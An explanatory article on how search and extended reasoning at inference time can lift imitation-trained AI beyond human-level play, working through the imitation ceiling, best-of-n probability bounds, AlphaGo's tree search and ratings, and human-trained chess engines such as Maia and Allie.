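# How search and extended reasoning at inference time can take AI past human-level performance

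## What it means to pass the human level by searching or thinking longer

Most current AI systems learn from people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting human text, and some well-known game programs started from records of human games. Developers can improve such a system by training it more, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights unchanged and use more computation on each problem, so that the system tries many answers, looks ahead or reasons at length before answering. Researchers call this extra computation inference-time compute, or test-time compute, because it happens after training, when the system is in use.

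It isn't obvious that extra computation should let a system outperform the people it learned from. The computation doesn't change the weights, and everything in them was learned by copying those people.

### Imitation and its ceiling

In the simplest form of imitation learning, a developer records what an expert did in different situations and trains a neural network to do the same. If the expert turned right at a junction, the network receives "turn right" as the correct answer. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method in which the network receives only the expert's chosen action, so it gets no score for the other turns.

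A language model does the same with text, where the "action" is the next token (a word or a piece of one). People differ, so the model learns a set of probabilities. If seven players in ten would move the knight in some chess position, a perfect imitator gives the knight move a probability of 0.7. A trained model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to moves, steps or answers before any search. A prior learned from human moves or human text is a human-derived prior.

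The imitation ceiling is the claim that a system trained to imitate people cannot do much better than those people. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), a robotics-style study, observed that imitation methods typically fail to outperform the demonstrator because they either copy the demonstrator directly or infer a goal that makes the demonstrator look nearly perfect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an AI safety paper, found no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the capability of the humans imitated.

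There is even a short proof of a version of it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered a learner with unlimited data from $k$ experts who all answer the same questions equally often. The best possible imitator $\hat f$ reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

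If three players find the right move 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, an AI that imitates all three finds it 50% of the time, which is worse than the best player.

But the proof assumes that the model draws its answers at random from its prior, and it doesn't have to. Suppose the three players' mistakes are spread over many different wrong moves. The right move, at 50%, is then the most probable one, and a program that always plays the most probable move gets this position right every time. This is usually called low-temperature sampling, and it in effect takes a majority vote among the people in the data.

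Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess, where ratings make the comparison easy. The standard scale is Elo, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. For a player who is $d$ points ahead, the expected score per game is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a draw counts as half a win. With a lead of 200 points, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.32, and $1/1.32$ is about 0.76. So the stronger player should take 76 points from 100 games, which is also the probability of winning if there are no draws. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. Only differences carry meaning, and only among players who belong to the same pool. A rating that a program earned against other programs can't simply be laid beside a grandmaster's.

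Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the move lists of Lichess chess games, leaving out every game with a player above a chosen rating. At near-zero temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 on Glicko-2, a rating system closely related to Elo. By the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95% of the available game points. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed 1500, and the researchers traced the difference to how varied the players' mistakes were in each set of games. A near-zero temperature works like a vote among the players, which removes errors they make separately but not errors they share.

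*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as one of three ways an imitator can outperform each of its sources. In the second, the imitator answers legal questions as lawyers do and cryptography questions as cryptographers do, which gives it broader knowledge than any one person, provided that people mostly write about what they know. In the third, it combines a fact known only to one source with a fact known only to another. In a test of voting with invented facts, a model trained on 100 simulated experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

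An imitator can therefore beat its best source. But all three routes clean up or recombine what the sources already had between them, and it is hard to see how these routes alone would take a model trained on weak amateurs to world-champion play. None of them involves search, so their gains should not be credited to it.

### Three things "past human level" can mean

The lowest bar for passing the human level is to do better than the average person the model learned to imitate. The chess models above cleared it, and so does a chatbot that knows more law than a typical writer on the internet. A much higher bar is to do better than the best living person, which in a game means beating the champion or earning a higher rating than any human in the same pool. A third sense of passing the human level is to go beyond anything people have produced, such as by proving a theorem nobody had proved.

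A system can pass the human level in one sense without passing it in another. A program can prove a new theorem and still be a worse mathematician overall than many people, and a chess engine can beat every human with moves that any grandmaster would have recognised as good.

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by the share of people they outperform at a task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the thresholds as over 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert" and 99% for "virtuoso", with "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. It reports that AlphaGo, the Go program from 2016, is rated superhuman. But in the version of the scale reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), AlphaGo is a virtuoso, one level below its successor AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. That version also measures percentiles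 among skilled adults, while the other uses people in general. Since the two accounts disagree even about AlphaGo, the label "superhuman" is hard to interpret without knowing which humans the system was compared with and how much time each side had.

The imitation ceiling is usually stated as a limit set by the people in the training data. Beating their average does little to show that a system has passed this limit, but a system that learned only from ordinary players and beats the best living player has clearly passed it.

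### Prior, candidates, evaluator, budget

Search, in the broad sense used here, means generating several candidate moves, steps or answers and evaluating them to decide which to choose or extend.

Systems that search or reason for longer differ in their prior, meaning what the model would do without search, and in where the model learned it. They also differ in how they generate candidates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for language models by where the computation goes. A system can use it all on one longer chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. It can write many complete answers and then pick one. Or it can score unfinished answers, extend the promising ones and drop the rest, as a game program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. A single long chain is the simplest to run, but if it starts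 from a misconception, the model can recover only by correcting itself later in the same chain.

The evaluator is whatever judges the candidates. Some evaluators are exact, such as the rules of Go, which determine who won a finished game, or a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a formal proof. A vote among the answers takes less computation but is less reliable. A neural network trained to predict who will win, or a second language model acting as judge, gives an estimate that can be wrong. Hariri and colleagues warn that a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a bad answer that such an estimate scores highly. More search can then make the result worse. A long chain of thought may have no separate evaluator, in which case the same weights both propose steps and detect mistakes in them.

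The budget is how much searching or reasoning the system may do. People measure it in samples, tokens, seconds or money, and these units don't convert neatly. For example, generating a thousand candidates and running one simple test on each can take a very different amount of compute from generating ten and having a second large model compare them pair by pair.

"Without new training" then means that the weights stay fixed while the system works on the problem, however they were trained beforehand. Many celebrated systems owe part of their performance to that earlier training. A game program may search with fixed weights but rely on an evaluator that its developers trained on millions of games. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to use a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, training that rewards it when, for instance, an automatic check finds its answer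 correct. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses extra computation at inference time, but a good part of its skill in using it came from reinforcement learning. The cleanest evidence about search comes from running the same weights with and without it.

### Ten steps at one in ten

Search can help a model with fixed weights because the model may give every correct step some probability and still almost never write a whole correct solution in one attempt. If a problem needs ten correct steps in a row, and the model gives the correct step a probability of 0.1 each time, the chance that one attempt is entirely correct is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the general rule that a chain of $r$ steps, each with success probability $q$, is correct with probability $q^r$.

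Sampling whole ten-step solutions and testing each one only at the end takes ten billion attempts on average, or a hundred billion sampled steps. If a perfect checker instead tests each step as it is written, the model can propose steps until one passes, which takes about ten proposals, and then move on to the next. The full solution then takes about a hundred sampled steps, a billionth as many, with the same model weights.

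Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, proved the same result for strings of $D$ coin flips in which only one string is acceptable. Sampling whole strings takes $2^D D$ calls to the model on average, or 10,240 when $D=10$. A perfect check after each symbol reduces the average to $2D$, or 20 calls when $D=10$.

The gap depends on the problem's length as much as on its difficulty. If the model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, about one in three whole solutions succeeds, and checking each step saves little. If the problem has a thousand steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, only about one in 23,000 whole solutions succeeds, but with the step-by-step check, about 1,010 step samples are enough.

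There is a general limit behind the poor showing of whole-solution sampling. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ under the prior, and the system draws $n$ complete answers and keeps one of them by any rule whatever. The rule can only keep the answer if it turned up, and the chance that it turned up at least once in $n$ draws is at most $np$. So choosing the best of $n$ whole samples can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers tie. Let $F$ be the chance that one draw scores no higher than the answer in question, and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best-of-$n$ procedure returns that answer with probability

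$$F^n-(F^-)^n=(F-F^-)\left(F^{n-1}+F^{n-2}F^-+\dots+(F^-)^{n-1}\right)\le np$$

since $F-F^-$ is just $p$ and none of the $n$ terms in the bracket exceeds 1.

A million whole attempts at the ten-step problem therefore succeed with a probability of at most one in ten thousand, however good the evaluator is. Checking each step avoids this limit because the gains from extra attempts multiply across steps. Ten candidates per step can raise the chance of success by a factor of up to ten at each step, or up to $10^{10}$ over all ten steps. The actual gain is smaller because all ten candidates will sometimes fail, but the system still solves the problem about 1.4% of the time. If the same hundred step samples were spent on ten whole solutions, the probability of success would be about one in a billion. An evaluator that can judge partial progress is therefore much more useful than one that can only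 judge finished solutions.

Search can find a necessary step that the prior makes rare, but no budget is enough if the prior gives that step a probability of zero. If one of the ten steps has probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the step-by-step search needs about 1,090 samples instead of 100. A human-derived prior can therefore lead past human performance, because search can find moves or constructions that people may almost never try, as long as it can identify them when they appear.

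The hard part is recognising which partial answers can still lead to success. The perfect checker in the proof by Botta and colleagues accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation of it succeeds, but hardly any real problems come with such a checker. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but many valid steps don't help complete the proof. The rules of chess likewise determine which moves are legal, but most of those moves are bad.

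Small errors in the checker also compound quickly. Suppose the checker in the ten-step example passes every correct step but also lets through 1% of the wrong ones. Wrong steps are nine times as common as right ones, so about 8% of the steps it accepts are wrong, and the finished solution is correct only 42% of the time. If it lets through 10% of the wrong steps, the finished solution is correct about one time in 600. Botta and colleagues note that a real checker's accuracy probably depends on how far a partial answer lies from the examples it learned from. This makes it harder to pass the human level, because a search that is finding new things will need its evaluator to score positions and arguments that look less and less like anything in the human record.

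## AlphaGo: tree search guided by a network trained on human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are little help in judging a half-finished game. Chess programs had beaten the best humans by looking some moves ahead and scoring the positions they reached, but nobody had found a way to score Go positions well enough for this to work. Playing out every possible game was also impossible, because with about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, there are roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, sequences of moves.

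DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, got around both problems with AlphaGo, which combined a network trained on human games to suggest moves, a network trained to evaluate positions, and a tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program as it stood in October 2015. The researchers also rated versions with parts missing, which shows roughly how much of AlphaGo's strength came from imitating people, from search and from further training.

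### Three networks and a fast policy

The policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. The team trained it by imitation learning to predict the human player's move in nearly 30 million positions. These came from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's top ranks. The most accurate version predicted the human's move in 57% of positions it had not trained on, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.

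AlphaGo played with a smaller network that was right about 55% of the time. The 57% version processed eight rotated and mirrored copies of every position, which took more than eleven times as long. The 57% version beat the smaller network in 69% of games without search, but won only 5% when used inside AlphaGo's search, because a slower network processes fewer positions in the time allowed for a move.

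The fast rollout policy is much cruder. It uses small patterns of stones around a candidate move and the previous move, and it predicts the human move only 24% of the time. But it chooses a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, so the program can use it to play a game to the end. It also learned from human games, using 8 million positions from another server.

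The goal, according to Google's January 2016 announcement, *AlphaGo*, was to "beat the best human players, not just mimic them". So the team copied the policy network and trained the copy by self-play, in about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch, training made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. The trained copy beat the human-trained policy in more than 80% of games, with neither using search.

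The value network takes a position and predicts who will win. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained on a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. To get varied positions, they let the human-trained policy play the first part of each game, inserted one random move and had the self-play policy finish.

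The finished program uses the human-trained policy, the rollout policy and the value network. It doesn't use the self-play policy directly, but the value network was trained on that policy's games. AlphaGo therefore learned which moves to consider from human games, and learned to judge positions partly through self-play.

### One simulation, step by step

During a game, AlphaGo's weights stay fixed while it runs Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used since the 2000s. The program builds a tree of positions by running many simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. For every move $a$ in a position, it stores the prior $P(a)$ from the policy network, the visit count $n(a)$, and the average value $Q(a)$ of the simulations that passed through the move. Values range from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

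A simulation begins at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

$$Q(a)+\frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}\,P(a)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and AlphaGo used $c=5$. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move is visited more, so in the long run the search chooses moves by their average value.

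When the simulation reaches the edge of the stored tree, the program evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives a prediction $v$. The rollout policy plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. The program mixes the two:

$$V=(1-\lambda)\,v+\lambda z,\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

It then adds one visit to every move along the path and includes $V$ in each move's average. Once a move has more than 40 visits, the program adds the resulting position to the tree and runs the policy network on it to get new priors. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a couple of lucky evaluations can inflate the average of a move it has hardly tried.

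Here is a small invented example. Suppose a position has three sensible moves and the program has run 100 simulations, so that the square root is 10:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 69 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.28 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The next simulation goes to C, although a human would play it only one time in fifty. If the value network gives the new position 0.4 and the rollout ends in a win, $V$ is 0.7, C's average rises to 0.45 and its score becomes 0.78, so the following simulation also goes to C. If the rollout ends in a loss instead, $V$ is −0.3, C's score drops to about 0.28, and the search goes back to A.

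If the averages settled at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.45, C would become the most visited move after a little over 500 simulations, and AlphaGo would play it. The search can therefore override the prior, but only with enough simulations and an accurate evaluation of C.

### What each part added

To measure what each component contributed, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among versions of AlphaGo and other Go programs, with about five seconds per move. They anchored the Elo scale to the 2908 rating of Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion.

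| Player | Source of candidate moves | Evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | human-trained policy | no search | 1517 |
| Search without the policy network | simpler move patterns | rollouts | 1457 |
| Search, policy and value network | human-trained policy | value network | 2177 |
| Search, policy and rollouts | human-trained policy | rollouts | 2416 |
| Full AlphaGo, one machine | human-trained policy | both | 2890 |
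| Fan Hui | | | 2908 |
| Full AlphaGo, many machines | human-trained policy | both | 3140 |

The cleanest comparison is between the policy network alone, rated 1517, and the same network with search and rollouts, rated 2416. Besides search, the stronger version added only the rules of Go and a crude rollout policy. Both the policy network and the rollout policy were trained on human games. The version with search won 96% of its games against the network alone. But search did little without a good prior. When simple patterns proposed the moves and the same kind of rollouts judged them, the program was rated 1457, slightly below the policy network without search.

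The ratings also allow a rough comparison with the people in the training data. Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program in the tournament, rated 1929 and had reached 6 dan on KGS, and the paper equates about 230 points with one dan. By that measure, the policy network alone was around 4 dan, weaker than all the players it had imitated, and search lifted it to about 8 dan. Starting instead from Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan, gives about 3 dan without search and 7 dan with it. Search seems to have taken the program from below the players it imitated to among the better ones, which is a large gain but doesn't put it above the best of them.

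The version with only human-trained networks did not reach professional strength either. Its rating of 2416 was 492 points below Fan Hui's, which implies an expected score of about 6% against him. Adding a value network trained on 30 million games of self-play raised the rating by 474 points. AlphaGo therefore needed further training as well as search to reach the professional level.

With the value network but no rollouts, AlphaGo rated 2177, lower than with rollouts but no value network. The version that averaged both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' different weaknesses: the value network only approximates the results of games between strong players, while rollouts give exact results, but for games between weak players. Averaging them presumably cancels some of the errors.

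This evidence is incomplete because the human-only version played on a single machine, and the paper gives no rating for it on more hardware. The full system gained 250 points when it ran on many machines. The same gain would have brought the human-only version to 2666, still well below Fan Hui, but its actual gain might have been different. Later researchers tested search over purely human-trained networks more directly.

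The team also tried using the stronger self-play policy in the search instead of the human-trained one, and AlphaGo got worse. They suggest that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best move. They report no test of that explanation, but it fits the selection rule. In the example above, a policy that gave C a prior of 0.0002 would have cut its bonus from 0.50 to 0.005, and the search would not have visited C again for a long time. A policy that plays alone should put its probability on the best move, but one that guides a search also has to give other good candidates enough probability to be explored. Human players turned out to be a good source of those candidates. The value network, however, worked better when it was derived from the self-play policy than from the human-trained one.

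### More hardware

The same weights also played better with more computation. Silver and colleagues varied the number of search threads, or simulations run at once, while keeping the time at two seconds per move. The program temporarily counts each simulation in progress as three lost games, so that other threads are less likely to follow the same sequence of moves.

On one machine with 8 graphics processors (GPUs), AlphaGo was rated 2203 with one thread and 2890 with forty. Going from one thread to two added 190 points and from two to four another 171, but going from sixteen to thirty-two added only 89. Gains also shrank in the distributed version. With 176 GPUs, 22 times as many, it was rated 3140, 250 points above the single machine with forty threads. Increasing the number to 280 added just 28 more.

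By the Elo formula, a 250-point lead means scoring about 81% against the single machine, so these later gains were still useful in a match, though smaller than the gain from either the policy network or the value network on a single machine. Even with one thread, the full AlphaGo rated above every other program in the tournament. During its match with Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had against the world champion Garry Kasparov, but its networks selected and evaluated those positions better.

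### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

Fan Hui played the distributed version of AlphaGo from 5 to 9 October 2015 and lost all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which were played with only the 30-second periods. AlphaGo's rating relative to humans rests on these ten games against one professional, and the calculation ignored the different time limits. The single-machine version's rating of 2890 looks nearly equal to Fan Hui's 2908, but he played the match against the distributed version.

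The European champion, whom AlphaGo had already beaten, was much weaker than the world's best players. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that two experts, Schaeffer and Fotland, still expected Lee Sedol to win the match DeepMind had arranged for March 2016. Lee had 18 world titles, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* placed him among the world's top three players. AlphaGo won four of the five games against him.

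The best-known moment came in the second game, on 10 March. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply to the move, and later said of it, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls the move decisive, though it is hard to show that any one move decided such a long game.

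Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the figure came from the human-trained policy network. (Dean also writes that this network alone won 11% of its games against Pachi, but in the 2016 paper that number belongs to an earlier network. AlphaGo's won 55%.)

A prior of 1 in 10,000 delays a move without ruling it out. The following estimates use the published selection rule and assume that an untried move has an even chance of winning. If all the moves looked equally good, visits would be proportional to the priors, and the move would get its first visit after about 10,000 simulations. If the leading move already had an average value of 0.2 (a 60% chance of winning), the first visit would come after roughly 170,000. Each processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second, so a single large machine could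 reach that number within seconds. The move would then need repeated good evaluations to become the most visited.

Move 37 is therefore an example of a search choosing a move to which its human-derived prior gave a very low probability. Search alone can't be credited with the choice, because the value network that helped to judge the move had learned from self-play. The low probability also doesn't prove that no person could have found the move. Google gave the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. The policy network estimates what strong players on a server usually do, and a champion with time to think can also find a move that hardly anyone would play.

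People have not caught up since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap in the deciding game. He also had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

The AlphaGo that beat Lee differed slightly from the program in the ratings table. Its policy and value networks were larger and had trained for longer, and it ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, instead of 176 GPUs. The most important change was in the value network's training data. In the published version, the value network learned from games that the self-play policy had played without search. For the Lee match, DeepMind trained it on fast games that AlphaGo had played against itself with search, and repeated the process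 several times. This was an early step towards AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that used no human games.

In a later DeepMind tournament, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 3739 and the version that beat Fan Hui 3144. Under the Elo formula, that 595-point gap means an expected score of about 97% for the Lee version. The two versions differed in hardware and network size as well as training, so the ratings don't show how much of the gap came from more computation during play. But some of AlphaGo's strength in the Lee match came from earlier searches, whose results had been stored in its weights during training.

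## Chess and Go networks trained only on human play, with and without search

AlphaGo's value network learned from self-play, so AlphaGo's victories don't show how far search can take a system that has learned only from people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this more cleanly in chess and Go. The policy and value function both learned from human games, and the researchers compared how each network played without search and with the same weights guiding a small tree search.

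For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a family of networks described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). Maia predicts the move a person would make, which is often not the best one, and it does so without search. It has nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess. They took the 1100, 1500 and 1900 models, each trained on about 10 million games from its own band. The average Lichess rating is 1525 and a tenth of players are above 2000, so even the 1900 band consists of good amateurs. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014.

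### What imitation alone achieved

The weakest Maia models, playing at low temperature, seem to be better than the people they imitate. But playing strength rises much less from one model to the next than it does between the groups of players they imitate, and Jacob and colleagues put the 1900 model hundreds of Elo points below its players. The exception is bullet chess, where players have about a minute for the whole game and can hardly calculate. In Go, networks trained on top players' games had also reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

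The usual explanation for the weak models' success is that individual mistakes average out. An example shows why this helps weak models more than strong ones. Suppose a game depends on ten decisions, and a model always plays the most common move among the players it was trained on. Six of the decisions are simple, and players who get them wrong do so in many different ways. The other four need calculation, and the most common move in each is a tempting mistake.

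| | Right on simple decisions | Right on decisions that need calculation | Expected right out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 60% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Model of weak players | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Strong player | 95% | 45% | 7.5 |
| Model of strong players | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |

The model trained on weak players' games beats those players comfortably. The model trained on strong players' games is no better than the first model, although strong players are much better than weak ones, because the mistakes strong players still make are ones they share.

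The results of *Transcendence* fit this pattern, since the models trained on weaker players' games surpassed those players and the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that moves varied least in the games of players rated up to 1500. These positions are mostly from openings and endgames, since nearly every middlegame position is unique. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders. The researchers caution that removing errors is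 not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

A network trained to predict strong players' moves could in principle match their play by sampling moves at random from its predictions, provided the probabilities were exactly right. To get them right, it would have to predict when a strong player would recognize a tempting move as a mistake. That depends on calculation that the network may be unable to reproduce in a single pass.

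In later games against people, imitation again fell short, though perhaps only at a higher level than Jacob and colleagues thought. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a network called Allie (this Zhang is not the lead author of *Transcendence*). They trained it on 91 million Lichess blitz games, which last a few minutes per player, and gave it both players' ratings as input. Without search, Allie and Maia both roughly matched opponents rated below 2100, which is hard to reconcile with a 1900 model playing hundreds of points below its band. Against opponents above 2400, however, Maia scored 12.5% and Allie 11.1%, even though Allie's training data, unlike Maia's, included games at that level and Allie was set to play at its opponents' strength.

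### What 50 playouts added

Jacob and colleagues then gave the same networks a tree search of 50 playouts per move, using AlphaGo's selection rule. A playout here is one simulation, which ends with the value network's estimate of the new position. They varied the constant $c$, which sets how strongly the prior steers the search. For each setting they measured how often the program's top choice was the move a human had actually played, and its score in 1,000 games against the raw network:

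| Setting | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against raw network | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against raw network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| $c=10$ | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| $c=5$ | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| $c=2$ | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| $c=1$ | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| $c=0.5$ | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

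The chess figures are for the 1900 model. At $c=1$, the searching program won more than 90% of the points in both games and predicted human moves better than the raw network did. The chess scores at $c=2$ and $c=0.5$ correspond to Elo leads of about 350 and 490 points. These gains come from the search, because the program used the same weights as the raw network and no part of it had learned from self-play or from an engine.

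Both programs drew their moves at random, so the search could have raised the score merely by concentrating probability on fewer moves, as a low temperature does. To check this, the researchers repeated the matches at a temperature of 0.3, which makes both programs choose their most probable moves much more often. At $c=10$ the chess score fell from 72.2% to 62.4%, so some of that gain probably came from this concentration. At $c=1$ the score hardly changed, from 92.2% to 92.9%.

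Search improved prediction by 0.2 percentage points for the 1100 model, 0.5 for the 1500 model and 1.1 for the 1900 model, which also suggests that it supplied something the raw networks lacked. The 1900 model's gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move, although the second figure rests on fewer games. Stronger players and players with more time presumably calculate more, so a program that looks ahead models them better.

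These results do not show superhuman play. Jacob and colleagues did not test the agents against people. In the matches, each agent played only against the same network without search, and a large lead over that weaker opponent may not carry over to others. The researchers conclude only that a well-tuned search would bring the chess agent closer to the 1900-rated players it was imitating.

### Value minus a penalty for leaving the prior

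It may seem odd that the same search can make a program both stronger and more human. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give a mathematical reason. They showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the distribution $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a)\;-\;\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y),\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

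Here $P$ is the prior, $Q(a)$ is the search's value estimate for move $a$, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The first term is the average value of the moves chosen. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,y)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

which is zero when $y$ equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. The solution is

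$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the shares add up to 1.

For example, suppose people play move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time, and the search values A at 0 and B at 0.2. When $N$ is much larger than the number of moves, $\lambda_N$ is about $c/\sqrt N$. With $c=2$ and 49 simulations, $\lambda_N$ is about 2/7, and the formula assigns 43% to A and 57% to B, so B becomes the more likely move but A still has a substantial probability. With $c=10$ and 49 simulations, the penalty is five times as large, and A gets 57%. With $c=2$ and 4,900 simulations, the penalty is a tenth as large as in the first case, and B gets 92%.

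A small search with a moderate $c$ corrects the human prior where the value estimates clearly disagree with it and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A slightly stronger human differs from a slightly weaker one in roughly the same way, which may be why prediction of human moves improved. An earlier Maia study had found that search with a standard engine's settings made prediction worse, and Jacob and colleagues also found worse prediction at $c=0.5$.

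The formula also suggests a problem with searching more. As $N$ grows, the result depends less on the prior and more on $Q$. In these programs $Q$ comes from a network that learned from human games, so if that network misjudges a type of position, a larger search will rely more on that misjudgement. Looking further ahead can still help, because later positions may be easier to judge and checkmate needs no estimate, but how much it helps has to be measured.

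### Games against people

Allie provides the best measurement in chess. It has a value function trained only on the results of human games, and Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of it, along with Maia, in a total of 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, the versions of Allie performed as follows:

| Version of Allie | Performance rating |
|---|---|
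| No search, moves drawn at random from the prior | 2136 |
| No search, always the most probable move | 2260 |
| Search with 50 playouts per move | 2318 |
| Search with 50 playouts on average, more in positions where people think longer | 2528 |

Always playing the most probable move added 124 points to Allie's rating, and a fixed amount of search added only 58 more, much less than the leads in Jacob and colleagues' matches might suggest. Allie had learned to predict how long a person would think, and searching more in positions where people usually slow down added another 210 points with the same average amount of search. Human data therefore helped determine where to search as well as which moves to consider.

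A rating of 2500 is in the top 0.5% on Lichess, and the researchers call it grandmaster level. The best players on the site are rated around 3000, so by the Elo formula Allie would score about 6% against them. Fifty playouts is a tiny search, as programs like AlphaZero examine tens of thousands of positions or more per move. Neither Allie's developers nor Jacob and colleagues tried a search of that size with a purely human-trained network. The closest comparison is the version of AlphaGo that used a human-trained policy and rollouts. It was rated 2416, well below professional level.

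Better networks can make up for some missing search, at least in predicting human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves without search. On the same positions, Allie predicts 55.9% with search and 55.7% without, despite having more than four times as many parameters. But Maia-3 is still weak at predicting the very best players' moves. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) kept Maia-3's weights fixed and trained a small model to re-rank its top 16 moves using evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. This reduced the prediction error (measured by log-likelihood) by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 22% for those above 3000. Even above 3000, the move played was among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. Sixteen is a large share of the legal moves in most positions, but Maia-3, which learned from human play, usually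 seems to include the elite player's move and rank it badly. Because Stockfish is far stronger than any person, Carlson's result can't show that a human-trained evaluator would rank the moves as well.

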